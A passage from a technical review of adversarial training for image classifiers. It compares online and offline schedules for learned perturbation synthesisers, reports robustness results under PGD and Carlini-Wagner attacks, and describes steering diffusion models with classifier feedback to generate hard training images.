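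Jiang and colleagues also replaced the synthesiser with a slimmer network that shrinks the image partway through. This cut the gradient version's time per epoch from about 620 seconds to 480, but training was unstable until they added a connection carrying the original input to the last layer. The resulting classifier scored 53.02% under 20-step PGD, slightly better than with the larger synthesiser, but only 42.72% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, nearly 11 points worse, so testing with PGD alone would have missed the loss of robustness.

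Their highest figures warrant more caution. They combined the gradient synthesiser with adversarial interpolation training, which pushes an image's internal features away from those of another image and alters its label. The classifier scored 91.65% on clean images and 79.20% under 100-step PGD. The PGD figure is higher than the 75.28% of the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison, which would be remarkable for a method from 2020. Accuracy fell to 73.46% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, so PGD had clearly failed to find some damaging changes, and a stronger attack might find more.

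### What the online schedule costs

An epoch takes 2.8 times as long as ordinary training with the image-only synthesiser, 5.8 times with the gradient version and 7.6 times with the two-step version. PGD training takes 12.3 times as long because it computes ten successive gradients for every batch. Over the 100 epochs that Jiang and colleagues used, ordinary training takes about 3 hours, the gradient version 17, the two-step version 22 and PGD training 36.

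The reduction in computation therefore comes from replacing ten gradient steps with one or two, so its size depends on how many steps the PGD baseline uses. Compared with two- or three-step PGD, the learned synthesiser might not reduce computation at all. The image-only version needs the least computation of the three, but it did not improve robustness in this experiment.

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) penalises the classifier's response along a fixed set of sensitive directions, so it needs neither a PGD search nor a trained synthesiser. The method is based on the observation that where a network behaves almost linearly, its local action determines the most damaging direction.

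### An early version with a gradient input

The gradient input goes back to 2017. Lee, Han and Lee (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Trainer*, gave a small convolutional network the gradient of the correct class's probability with respect to the image, written Δ. They trained it to minimise

$$F(x+G(\Delta))_y + c\,\|G(\Delta)\|_2^2$$

Here F(·)_y is the probability that the classifier gives the correct label. The second term discourages large changes but sets no hard limit. If c is too low, the synthesiser makes huge changes, and if it is too high, it makes none, so the developer must search for a suitable value. The two networks alternate, taking one training step each, and the classifier gives equal weight to clean and altered images. The synthesiser's learning rate is a thousandth of the classifier's.

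The main benefit was better accuracy on ordinary test images. Lee and colleagues repeated each experiment 50 times with different starting weights:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-100 clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.48% | 44.32% |
| Random perturbations | 77.59% | 44.43% |
| One-step gradient attack (better of two versions) | 78.12% | 45.67% |
| Dropout | 78.49% | 46.29% |
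| Learned synthesiser | 80.33% | 50.44% |
| Learned synthesiser and dropout | 81.62% | 50.71% |

The standard deviations are all below 0.75 points, so chance cannot explain the gains. But Lee and colleagues deliberately used a small classifier without batch normalisation or weight decay, which left more room for improvement than a modern network would have.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the synthesiser helps because it can adapt the size of the change to each image. A one-step attack changes every image by the same amount, although some images need only a slight change to fool the classifier and others are still classified correctly after a large one. The synthesiser can also exploit the classifier's non-linear behaviour, which a single gradient step does not account for.

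The evidence on robustness is limited. The classifier withstood one-step attacks better than a classifier trained on such attacks, but Lee and colleagues did not test it with PGD. Training took three to four times as long as one-step adversarial training. Wang and Yu object that the two networks optimise related but different losses, so training is not a single min-max game.

### A synthesiser that receives only noise

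In *Robustness-via-Synthesis*, Baytaş and Deb use a synthesiser that turns 640 random numbers into a perturbation without receiving the image, its label or any pixel gradient. They argue that a synthesiser conditioned on one image may overfit to a subtle change around it, while random input encourages varied perturbations. They also clip the output to the perturbation budget instead of using tanh, because tanh pushed most pixel changes to the two extremes.

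The synthesiser is trained to maximise the optimal transport distance between the classifier's internal features for the clean images in a batch and for the altered ones, rather than to cause misclassification directly. This distance is the smallest total squared distance needed to move one set of points onto the other. The classifier minimises cross-entropy on the altered images plus the same optimal transport distance. For each batch, the synthesiser is updated once and generates new perturbations, and then the classifier is updated once.

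On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the classifier kept almost all of its clean accuracy, but its robustness depended heavily on the attack:

| Attack | Robustness-via-Synthesis | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.17% | 87.25% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 69.02% | 49.67% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 57.50% | 45.91% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 48.62% | 45.29% |
| Carlini-Wagner, 20 steps | 41.21% | 46.99% |
| Carlini-Wagner, 100 steps | 27.54% | 46.54% |
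| AdvGAN | 72.44% | 84.98% |

Baytaş and Deb's classifier leads the PGD-trained classifier by 19 points under seven-step PGD and by 3 points at 100 steps, but trails it by 19 points under the longer Carlini-Wagner attack. Between 7 and 100 PGD steps, their classifier loses 20 points and the PGD-trained one loses 4. Both PGD attacks have the same perturbation budget, so the longer one does more damage only by finding changes that the shorter one missed. The deficit under Carlini-Wagner, the strongest attack they tested, contradicts their description of their robustness as better than that of standard PGD training.

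Most of the robustness also comes from the classifier's additional loss term. Removing that term reduced accuracy under 20-step PGD from 57.50% to 24.55%, while keeping it but training the synthesiser on cross-entropy reduced it to 52.01%. The synthesiser's loss mattered much more on SVHN, a house-number dataset. There, the same two changes reduced accuracy from 60.53% to 6.66% and 29.29%, respectively.

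### Training for accuracy on traffic signs

Online training can also serve the second aim, improving accuracy on difficult natural inputs. In *A Three-Player GAN*, Vandenhende, De Brabandere and colleagues (2019) generate whole traffic-sign images from random noise and a class label. They train the generator to produce images that a discriminator classifies as real and the classifier mislabels.

The link between synthesiser and classifier is a gradient reversal layer. It passes images forward unchanged, but on the way back it multiplies the gradient by −λ. One backward pass of the classifier's ordinary loss therefore pushes the synthesiser to raise that loss. The weight λ grows with the fraction p of training completed:

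$$\lambda = 0.1\left(\frac{2}{1+e^{-10p}}-1\right)$$

λ starts at 0, reaches 0.046 after a tenth of training and is close to 0.1 by the halfway point. Keeping it small gives realism priority over difficulty. The paper's formula subtracts 1 after multiplying by 0.1, which would make λ negative and reward easy images. The version here fits the paper's description of a weight that grows during training.

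Vandenhende and colleagues first train the synthesiser and discriminator as an ordinary conditional GAN. During the game, the classifier's batches mix dataset images, images from the current synthesiser and images from the original GAN generator. The original generator's images are included to stop the classifier forgetting examples that were difficult early on. They serve the same purpose as a cache, but the developer stores only one old network.

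The dataset, CURE-TSR, has 14 types of sign. The experiment used its simulated images in clear weather and in various levels of snow, rain and darkness.

| Training data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dataset images only | 83.38% |
| Dataset images and ordinary GAN images | 83.23% |
| Dataset images and images from the three-player game | 85.41% |

Training on adversarially generated images gave a gain of two points, or about 12% fewer errors. Ordinary generated images did not help, so the gain probably comes from the difficulty of the adversarial ones. However, the results table shows no repeated runs, and the benefit on real roads is unknown because the test images were also simulated.

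Label drift is another concern. In a toy experiment with two overlapping classes of points, the synthesiser learned to place its points in the overlap. Vandenhende and colleagues count this as success because those points are hard to classify, but some are hard because either label could be right, and training on them cannot teach the classifier a better answer. In the traffic-sign experiment, the discriminator also receives the label and can penalise an image of the wrong sign, but nobody checked the generated labels by hand.

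### Generating the data and leaving the attack to PGD

In *Rob-GAN* (Liu and Hsieh, 2019), a conditional GAN supplies extra training images while PGD does the attacking. Liu and Hsieh added the generated images because they noticed that PGD-trained classifiers are much more robust on their training images than on test images. During joint training, PGD alters the real images before the discriminator receives them. In a final step, the discriminator's classification branch trains on PGD-altered versions of both real and generated images.

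On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget equivalent to about 10/255, robust accuracy rose from 23.58% with PGD training alone to 30.25%, while clean accuracy hardly changed (81.45% and 81.1%). On 143 classes of ImageNet, clean accuracy rose from 20.05% to 32.4%. This approach requires all the computation of PGD training plus that of training a GAN, so it suits a developer who is short of data rather than computing time.

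### Designs from 2025 and 2026

Some recent designs, such as *UniGame* (2025), combine the online and offline schedules. *UniGame* trains a small synthesiser inside a multimodal model that interprets and generates images. The synthesiser alters the model's internal representation of an image by no more than a fixed amount, and the model decodes the result into a new picture. A buffer keeps the pictures that are hard enough and pass a check on their meaning. The part of the model that interprets images then trains on clean samples and the buffer. It plays a min-max game with the synthesiser, as in the online schedule, but the stored pictures can be replayed later, as in the offline one.

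At the start of each epoch, *The Power of Many* (2025) gives the classifier new random weights and freezes them until the epoch ends. The synthesiser therefore cannot overfit to the weaknesses of any one network and has to learn patterns that work against many. After training, its own weights are frozen permanently, and developers can use it as a ready-made augmentation when training other classifiers. This avoids the instability of training two networks against each other, but the synthesiser cannot adapt to the weaknesses of the classifier that later trains on its output.

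For time-series data, Baronov and colleagues still train against a frozen classifier but apply the synthesiser repeatedly, as in the two-step version of learning to learn. One of their examples uses six steps and freezes the first four during training. If gradients pass only through the last two, a longer attack need not take much more compute to train, which would ease the limit that kept Jiang and colleagues to two steps.

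## Offline and online compared: robustness, accuracy and cost

A fair test of the offline and online schedules would train the same synthesiser under both, with the same number of updates, and then attack the two classifiers in the same way. Each of the studies below changes the attacker, the network or the training data along with the schedule, so each gives only an imperfect comparison.

### Static examples against a co-trained synthesiser

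Wang and Yu made the closest comparison. Their static examples came from three gradient attacks on one undefended classifier: FGSM, ten-step PGD and a one-step attack towards the class the classifier ranks least likely. They trained a new classifier on these examples and the clean images, and compared it with the classifier from their online schedule. The table gives accuracy under white-box attack, with PGD training for reference on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

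| Dataset and budget | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Static examples | 98.65% | 2.52% | 0.00% |
| | Online synthesiser | 99.03% | 94.66% | 87.09% |
| | PGD | 98.70% | 95.46% | 92.92% |
| SVHN, 0.05 | Static examples | 95.30% | 79.16% | 2.74% |
| | Online synthesiser | 96.34% | 91.51% | 37.97% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/256 | Static examples | 87.17% | 57.91% | 11.35% |
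| | Online synthesiser | 91.08% | 72.81% | 44.28% |
| | PGD | 75.30% | 47.63% | 41.16% |

The online classifier does better than the static one in every column. On MNIST, the classifier trained on static examples was even less accurate under FGSM than an undefended classifier, which kept 23.70% accuracy.

On SVHN, PGD training gave higher accuracy than the online synthesiser under PGD, but lower accuracy on clean images and under FGSM. The online synthesiser's small lead over PGD training on CIFAR-10 depends on the size of the classifier. When each layer had ten times as many filters, PGD training reached 60.15% accuracy under PGD and the online synthesiser reached 49.55%. The online synthesiser was still more accurate on clean images, at 91.32% against 83.50%.

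Black-box attacks give a less consistent ranking. Here Wang and Yu computed PGD examples on separately trained networks and tried them on each classifier:

| Dataset | Training | From an ordinary network | From a PGD-trained network | From an online-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Static examples | 93.91% | 88.12% | 89.61% |
| | Online synthesiser | 96.19% | 95.24% | 95.78% |
| SVHN | Static examples | 93.88% | 54.81% | 93.21% |
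| | Online synthesiser | 88.04% | 57.52% | 81.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | Static examples | 85.19% | 67.41% | 70.98% |
| | Online synthesiser | 79.48% | 74.04% | 66.74% |

Two of the three sources of attack examples give the static classifier an advantage. The ordinary network differs only in its random seed from the one that supplied the static training examples, so the static classifier has trained on nearly the same attack. The online-trained network is a copy of the online classifier, and Wang and Yu found that examples usually transfer best between networks trained by the same method. The PGD-trained network is the most neutral source, and against its examples the online classifier leads on all three datasets, by 3 to 7 points. Wang and Yu do not conclude which approach is better against black-box attacks.

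The two methods also used different attackers. The static examples came from one round of gradient attacks on a single undefended network, while the online examples came from a learned synthesiser that kept adapting. The 33-point gap under PGD on CIFAR-10 therefore cannot be attributed to the schedule alone. An offline synthesiser retrained over several rounds might have closed much of it.

Online training also left weaknesses that its own synthesiser had not exposed. When Wang and Yu froze the finished CIFAR-10 classifier and trained a new synthesiser of the same design against it, accuracy fell from 91.08% to 53.68%. A developer who trains online should therefore run this offline attack after training.

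### The case for static examples

One clear advantage of static examples is that the classifier cannot weaken them. When the attack depends on the classifier in training, the classifier can reduce its loss either by resisting the attack or by causing the attack to produce weaker examples. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) showed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that one-step adversarial training often leads to weaker examples. A one-step attack achieved 19% of the loss of a stronger iterative attack on an ordinary ImageNet classifier, but only 7% on a classifier trained against the one-step attack. Adding a small random step before the attack's gradient step cut the latter classifier's accuracy from 73.4% to 35.2%, which is a sign of gradient masking.

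For each batch, their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, randomly picks either the current classifier or one of several frozen, pretrained networks. It computes one-step adversarial examples on that network and replaces half the batch with them. The method is therefore only partly static. Tramèr and colleagues considered using a learned generator instead, but expected it to need careful tuning so that neither network overpowered the other. Wang and Yu later ran into this problem.

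The ImageNet results below use a budget of 16/256. The last column gives the lowest accuracy across 20 attacks computed on networks not used in training.

| Classifier | Source of adversarial examples | Clean | White-box, one step | Worst black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | None | 78.0% | 30.4% | 48.8% |
| | Itself | 78.0% | 73.4% | 59.2% |
| | Itself and two frozen networks | 76.4% | 70.0% | 66.0% |
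| | Itself and three frozen networks | 75.8% | 56.7% | 66.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | None | 80.4% | 49.3% | 55.6% |
| | Itself | 80.2% | 78.6% | 65.5% |
| | Itself and two frozen networks | 79.8% | 74.0% | 73.0% |

Two frozen networks add about seven points of black-box accuracy and lower clean accuracy by at most 1.6 points. A third adds only 0.6 points and lowers white-box accuracy by 13 points. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the main benefit comes from separating the attack from the classifier, and that variety among the frozen networks matters less. On MNIST, though, variety mattered for one of the four architectures they tried. Adding a single frozen network lowered its worst black-box accuracy from 67.5% to 61.4%, and using three raised it to 70.2%.

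This protection does not extend to white-box attacks that take several steps or begin with a random step. Those attacks did about as much damage as they did to the classifier trained only on its own examples. Tramèr and colleagues prove a bound on the error under a future black-box attack, but the bound is useful only if that attack is not much stronger than the ones used in training.

A public competition in 2017 tested the method against other people's attacks. The Inception ResNet v2 classifier ranked first among 70 defences in the opening round, with 95.3% accuracy; the runner-up had 89.9%. Tramèr and colleagues then released the network, so competitors could compute attacks on it directly. The winner of the final round used other techniques and averaged 95.3% accuracy, but fell to 11.8% under its worst attack. Another defence randomly altered images before passing them to the released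 network, and its accuracy of at least 53.6% under every attack was the best worst-case result.

*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (Bender, Li and colleagues, 2020) calls static examples "offline" and continually regenerated ones "online". Its classifier is a Bayesian neural network, which draws some of its weights at random each time it runs. On MNIST, training on static examples raised the classifier's accuracy under black-box attack from 56.4% to 93.6%, but its accuracy under white-box PGD was still only 2.1%.

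Their CIFAR-10 results seem to favour offline training much more strongly, but gradient masking is a likely explanation. At a budget of 0.035, the Bayesian network trained on static examples kept 57.8% accuracy under PGD, while an ordinary network trained online kept 31.1%. As the budget rose from 0.015 to 0.07, the Bayesian network's accuracy fell only from 58.2% to 57.3%, while the online network's fell from 58.3% to 10.3%. An attack allowed to make changes almost five times as large should have lowered the Bayesian network's accuracy far more. The two setups also differ in the type of network and the strength of the attack used in training.

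### Why rounds can go in circles

Offline retraining has its own problem if each round uses only the newest examples. Suppose each input has two features. The first equals the label y, which is +1 or −1, and the second equals 0.1y. The attack can change each feature by up to 0.3. In each round, the developer fits a linear classifier to the latest adversarial points by least squares, choosing the smallest weights that fit them exactly.

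| Training points | Fitted weights | Where the next attack moves the points |
|---|---|---|
| Clean: (y, 0.1y) | (0.99, 0.10) | (0.7y, −0.2y) |
| Round 1: (0.7y, −0.2y) | (1.32, −0.38) | (0.7y, 0.4y) |
| Round 2: (0.7y, 0.4y) | (1.08, 0.62) | (0.7y, −0.2y) |

The third attack is the same as the first, so the cycle repeats without end. Feature 2 is so weak that the attack can reverse its sign. The classifier then learns the reversed relationship, and the next attack reverses it again.

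Fitting both stored rounds together ends the cycle. The weights w₁ and w₂ must satisfy

$$0.7w_1 - 0.2w_2 = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.7w_1 + 0.4w_2 = 1$$

which gives w₂ = 0 and w₁ = 1.43. The classifier now ignores feature 2, and the attack gains nothing by changing it. Mixing in clean data, the usual precaution, is not enough here. If each round uses the clean points and the newest adversarial ones, w₂ alternates between −1.11 and +0.91.

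With only one weak feature, the cycle is harmless because feature 1 is strong enough to keep every answer correct. With seven copies of feature 2, the classifier trained on clean data still withstands the attack, but the classifier retrained in round 1 gets every attacked input wrong. Every later classifier does too, although each fits its own training points perfectly. Storing the data from both rounds brings robust accuracy back to 100%.

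Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, prove a general version of this result for linear classifiers. They assume that, given the label y, the features are independent and each has mean yμ for some constant μ. They call a feature non-robust if the size of μ is no larger than the perturbation budget, so that the attack can move the feature's mean to zero or beyond. The attacker and the classifier take turns, each responding optimally to the other's last move. Under these conditions, a nonzero weight on a non-robust feature cannot keep the same sign in the next round.

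A weight could still settle at zero under that rule, so Balcan and colleagues describe data on which the weights never settle. One feature matches the label with a fixed probability, and many others are weakly informative, each with an average less than half the budget. With enough weak features and a strong enough penalty on large weights, the classifier keeps relying on the weak features and its weights never converge.

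The same game has an equilibrium, a pair of moves where neither side can gain by changing only its own move. At equilibrium, the classifier gives every non-robust feature zero weight. The attack that produces this result is weaker than the one used in the rounds. It moves the average of each non-robust feature exactly to zero, so the classifier has nothing to learn from those features. A full-strength attack pushes the average past zero and creates a new pattern.

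Balcan and colleagues simulated the game with about 2,000 weak features and one strong feature that matched the label 70% of the time. When the attacker and classifier took turns, the classifier reached 100% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy. The best attack on a linear classifier has a simple formula, so the worst-case loss can also be minimised directly. This produced about 70% clean and robust accuracy.

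Their experiment on telling handwritten 0s from 1s varied how many gradient steps the classifier took before the attack was recomputed. With one step, alternating classifier and attack updates was about as robust as minimising the worst-case loss. Two steps lowered robust accuracy by about 10 points, and three by almost 20. Updating the attack frequently, as in the online schedule, therefore avoided the loss of robustness caused by fitting each attack too closely. The classifier was linear and the attack exact, so a deep network with a learned synthesiser may behave differently.

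### Cycling in a deep network

Hamm and Mehra (2017), in *Machine vs Machine*, observed similar behaviour in a convolutional network for MNIST. In each round they computed FGSM examples against the latest classifier and retrained it on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial images. They also tried alternating the two steps throughout training, as in the online schedule. These are the accuracies at a budget of 0.2 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1:

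| Classifier | Attack made against the original | Attack made against the round-1 classifier | New attack on this classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.7% | 78.5% | 6.7% |
| After round 1 | 98.9% | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| After round 2 | 9.6% | 99.0% | 16.0% |
| After round 80 | 91.3% | 94.7% | 86.9% |
| Alternating updates | 84.3% | 96.6% | 97.4% |
| Alternating updates with a penalty | 91.8% | 91.5% | 97.3% |

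The second round of retraining erased nearly all the protection gained in the first. After 80 rounds the classifier resisted old and new attacks fairly well, but alternating updates did better against a new attack. This comparison nearly isolates the effect of the schedule because the attack is held fixed, but the data mixture also differs, since the alternating version trained only on altered images.

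The high scores also apply only to FGSM. Hamm and Mehra trained a small synthesiser against the finished classifiers, and at the same budget it reduced accuracy to 0% for the 80-round classifier and 4.4% for the one trained with the penalty. On CIFAR-10, 40 rounds of retraining appeared to beat alternating updates at a budget of 0.08, with accuracies of 66.2% and 51.5% under a new FGSM attack, but a learned attack cut the 40-round classifier's accuracy to 20.3%.

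### Anticipating the attacker's reply

The penalty in the last row of that table comes from Hamm and Mehra's minimax defence. Ordinary alternating updates treat the attacker as fixed while the classifier improves. The minimax defence instead chooses the classifier's weights on the assumption that the attacker will respond optimally to them. That response can't be computed exactly for a deep network, so Hamm and Mehra approximate it with one gradient step. Accounting for how that step depends on the classifier's weights adds a penalty like the one Wang and Yu use to stop zigzagging. The penalty grows with the squared gradient of the loss with respect to whatever the attacker adjusts (the altered images for FGSM, or the synthesiser's weights for a learned attack).

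Hamm and Mehra also used the penalty when they trained a classifier and a synthesiser together. On MNIST, the penalty made little difference at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.4, the classifier trained with the penalty was 63.6% accurate against a newly trained synthesiser, compared with 10.3% for the one trained without it.

On CIFAR-10 the penalty had no consistent effect, and neither version gave much protection against FGSM. Accuracy under FGSM was 22% to 28%, compared with 18% to 23% for an undefended classifier. The synthesiser had only three fully connected layers of 300 units and may have been too weak to attack photographs effectively. The image-only synthesiser that Jiang and colleagues trained online also failed on CIFAR-10, so frequent updates alone do not make up for a weak synthesiser.

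### Keeping old examples or old synthesisers

Training on cached examples penalises the classifier for forgetting an earlier attack. This is related to fictitious play in game theory, where each player responds to the average of the opponent's past moves instead of the latest one. Fictitious play converges in two-player zero-sum games with a finite number of moves, but this guarantee does not extend to a pair of neural networks. A cache protects only against the kinds of attack already in it, and Dunn and colleagues' new synthesisers still succeeded after 30 rounds with a cumulative pool.

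Storing the old synthesisers takes less space than storing their output. A set of 80,000 uncompressed colour images measuring 224 by 224 pixels takes about 12 gigabytes, while a synthesiser with a million weights takes about 4 megabytes. An old synthesiser can also alter images that were not in the original training set, or new crops of the same image. However, each example needs an extra forward pass, and each run can produce images that nobody has checked.

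Using several synthesisers at once can also help. In the online schedule, a developer can draw each batch from the current synthesiser or a randomly chosen older one, much as ensemble adversarial training alternates between networks. Wang and Yu suggest combining static examples with adapting synthesisers. Hamm and Mehra propose training against whichever of several attackers currently causes the highest loss, but they did not test this because of the computation needed to run every attacker before each update.

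### What each schedule costs

Offline training takes less computation than online training when one synthesiser is enough, but repeated rounds remove that advantage. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Wang and Yu trained each offline attack network for 200,000 steps and their online synthesiser for a million. Five such offline rounds would therefore need as many synthesiser steps as one online run, and the classifier would also have to be retrained in each round. Jiang and colleagues found that online training still takes several times as long per epoch as ordinary training.

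Stored examples save the most computation when several classifiers can use them, because they only have to be made once. Ensemble adversarial training could save computation in a similar way by storing the frozen networks' gradients for the whole training set. With two frozen networks, only a third of the batches would then need new attack gradients. But Inception v3 took 280 epochs to converge with this method, compared with 187 for ordinary one-step adversarial training. By a rough count, the longer run would need about 16% more gradient computations even with the stored gradients. Tramèr and colleagues did not store the gradients, so they had to use smaller batches, which they give as one reason for the slow convergence.

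### Choosing a schedule

The schedule should usually depend on the aim, unless a practical constraint rules out the preferred option. For example, someone who can only supply training data cannot use the online schedule, even if they want robustness to white-box attacks. A developer who needs both human review and frequent updates can compromise by running many short offline rounds and checking a sample from each. Offline training is also better suited to slow generators, although some methods select diffusion-model images while the classifier trains.

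| Consideration | Situation | Suggested schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Better accuracy on rare natural inputs | Offline, with a cache from every round and tests on real images |
| Aim | Resistance to attacks transferred from other networks | Static examples from several frozen networks, mixed with examples made against the current classifier |
| Aim | Resistance to white-box attacks | Online, with the classifier's gradient as an input to the synthesiser; compare with PGD training, especially for a large classifier |
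| Computing budget | Enough for one synthesiser and one retraining run | Offline, with a single round and modest expectations of robustness |
| Computing budget | Several classifiers need the same kind of examples | Offline, with one shared store |
| Computing budget | Enough for a long joint run | Online, with some older synthesisers kept in use and a new one trained at the end as a test |
| Label review | The allowed changes could alter the correct label | Offline, with a check before any example enters the cache |
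| Label review | A small pixel budget or fixed limits keep the labels correct | Either |
| Access to the training loop | The developer can supply data but cannot change how the classifier trains | Offline |
| Access to the training loop | The developer controls both networks and their updates | Either, according to the aim |

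## Using a pretrained diffusion model as the synthesiser

Most of the synthesisers described so far had to learn to make images realistic and difficult at the same time, and these aims often conflicted. A developer can instead start from a diffusion model pretrained on a very large collection of images. This model already makes realistic images, so the developer only has to steer it towards ones that the classifier gets wrong.

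### How a diffusion model works and how to steer it

To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to images and teach a network to predict the noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, over perhaps 30 steps. Each step follows the gradient of log p(x), which points towards more probable images. Guidance adds a second gradient, which points towards images that fit a text prompt or class label. Stronger guidance makes the images more typical of the class and less varied.

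A classifier's weaknesses can steer this process in three ways:

| Method | What the developer trains to steer the model | What stays frozen during generation |
|---|---|---|
| Add the classifier's gradient during sampling | Nothing | Diffusion model and classifier |
| Learn prompts that produce failures | A few vectors that take the place of words in the prompt | Diffusion model and classifier |
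| Generate without the classifier's gradient and select hard cases | Nothing, although some methods first fine-tune the diffusion model on the task's images | Diffusion model and classifier |

### Adding the classifier's gradient during sampling

Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2023), in *Feedback-guided Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Classification*, add a third gradient to each step:

$$\nabla_x \log p(x) + \gamma\,\nabla_x \log p(y\mid x) + \omega\,\nabla_x C(x,y,f)$$

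The weight γ sets how strongly the diffusion model keeps the image in class y, and the weight ω sets how strongly guidance from the classifier f pushes it towards higher values of the criterion C. Three criteria were tested: the classifier's loss, the entropy of its prediction (which is highest when it gives all classes equal probability) and a hardness score that measures how far the classifier's internal features for the image lie from the class average.

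The classifier needs a clean image, but halfway through sampling the image is still noisy. Finishing the image at every step just to compute a gradient would be very slow. The method therefore uses the diffusion model's current noise prediction ε to estimate the finished image in one go:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon(x_t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

Here x_t is the noisy image and α_t is the known share of signal left at step t. The estimate is blurry but good enough to guide the colours and shapes.

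The synthetic images are generated offline in a single round, and the final classifier trains from scratch on the real and synthetic images together. The main test used ImageNet-LT, which has 115,800 photographs in 1,000 classes, with 5 to 1,280 per class. The synthetic images brought every class up to about 1,300 images.

A text prompt alone sometimes produced the wrong object. For example, "sorrel" is a horse in this dataset, but the diffusion model generated the plant. The method therefore also gives the model a random real image from the class, and randomly deletes parts of that image's encoding (dropout) to make the results more varied. The validation results show the effect of these refinements separately from the effect of the feedback. Rare classes are those with fewer than 20 real images. Coverage measures how much of the variety in the real images also appears in the generated ones.

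| Synthetic images | Accuracy, all classes | Accuracy, rare classes | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt only | 59.52% | 50.74% | 0.690 |
| Text, real image and dropout | 60.16% | 54.79% | 0.722 |
| The same, guided by loss | 62.19% | 54.78% | 0.639 |
| The same, guided by hardness score | 57.7% | 56.57% | 0.820 |
| The same, guided by entropy | 65.7% | 57.7% | 0.614 |

Entropy guidance added 5.5 points overall and 2.9 on rare classes. Most of the total gain on rare classes came from simply having more images. In the test results, a method with the same loss function but no synthetic images classified 32.1% of rare-class images correctly, compared with 50.3% with ordinary diffusion images and 59.1% with entropy guidance.

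Feedback seemed to matter more on NICO++, a set of animals and objects photographed in six contexts, such as grass or water. Accuracy on the worst combination of class and context was 35.0% with real images only, 32.7% with unguided diffusion images and 49.2% with entropy guidance. Average accuracy stayed between 85% and 86%, so it did not reflect this improvement. However, the unguided images were generated from text prompts alone, while the guided version also received real images, which may explain some of the difference.

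### Generating more images when accuracy stalls

Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, extend entropy guidance to many rounds. Their classifier trains on synthetic images only, with a set of real images kept for validation:

1. Generate an initial set of images without feedback and start training the classifier.
2. Check accuracy on the real validation images at regular intervals.
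3. When accuracy has stopped improving for a set number of checks, generate a new batch guided by the current classifier's entropy.
4. Add the batch to the stored images and continue training on all of them.
5. Towards the end, stop adding images and lower the learning rate.

This resembles a series of short offline rounds, except that the classifier continues from its current weights and its accuracy determines when each round starts. The new images change as the classifier improves. School buses generated early on were grey or oddly coloured, while later ones had unusual shapes and viewpoints.

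The ImageNet results below compare deliberate practice with generating the whole dataset in advance, without feedback. All classifiers trained for 100,000 steps.

| Images in the final dataset | Generated in advance | Deliberate practice | Guided rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320,000 | 39.3% | 42.6% | 1 |
| About 650,000 | 42.5% | 47.9% | 1 |
| 1.3 million | 44.1% | 50.2% | 1 |
| 13 million | 45.6% | 51.2% | 19 |

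Training on 640,000 images generated with feedback gave better results than training on 13 million generated without it. In a longer run, the method reached 55.1%, still well short of the 82.6% for a classifier trained on 1.3 million real photographs. On sketches, it outperformed that classifier, by 36.0% to 32.5%.

On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues also tested the feedback separately from the timing. Deliberate practice reached 68.0% accuracy. With ω set to zero, which removes the feedback but still adds new images whenever accuracy stalls, it reached 61.6%, almost the same as generating all the images in advance. The gain therefore came from the feedback, and adding images gradually made almost no difference by itself.

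### Learning prompts that produce failures

In *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models*, Yeo, Atanov and colleagues (2024) add a few made-up words to the prompt and use the classifier's feedback to train the vectors that represent them. Gradients of the loss pass back through the frozen classifier and every denoising step of the frozen diffusion model, but update only these vectors. Of the methods in this section, this is the closest to the synthesisers described earlier, because the trained vectors can be reused.

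The labels come from parts of the image that generation must preserve. For animal photographs, the method keeps the original animal and redraws its surroundings. For depth estimation, where a network predicts how far away each pixel is, an add-on called ControlNet makes the new image follow a known depth map.

A prompt trained only to cause failures may produce images unlike any the classifier will be used on. In one experiment, the training photographs showed waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land, while the test set had every combination. Prompts trained only to cause failures did no better than the plain prompt "nature", and did worse when more images were used. Yeo and colleagues therefore add a second loss, which rewards similarity to a text description or to a few unlabelled images of the target conditions. With both losses, the method mostly produced the missing combinations,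 waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

They also tested whether the images help only the network that supplied the feedback. They fine-tuned each classifier below on 2,224 generated images to classify photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations. The ViT is a transformer, so its architecture differs from the ResNet's.

| Source of the prompts | ResNet accuracy | ViT accuracy |
|---|---|---|
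| Plain prompt, no feedback | 72.94% | 73.07% |
| Both losses, feedback from the ResNet | 83.97% | 72.61% |
| Both losses, feedback from the ViT | 83.87% | 77.21% |

Yeo and colleagues conclude that feedback produces data tailored to a particular model. The ViT's results support this, but the ResNet did equally well with either set. The ResNet's 11-point gain also includes the benefit of using unlabelled images from the new locations.

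The depth experiments give a cleaner estimate because one version used no information about the target. Under common image corruptions such as blur, the average error fell from 4.93 to 4.36 with learned prompts, but was 4.96 with random prompts. When each image also started from a noised copy of the original, the error fell to 4.20, but the error on clean images rose from 2.35 to 2.59.

### Building on the images that the classifier finds hard

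Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GenDataAgent*, never pass the classifier's gradient to the diffusion model. They first fine-tune the diffusion model on the task's real images and train the classifier on those images for 30 epochs. Each later iteration then has four steps:

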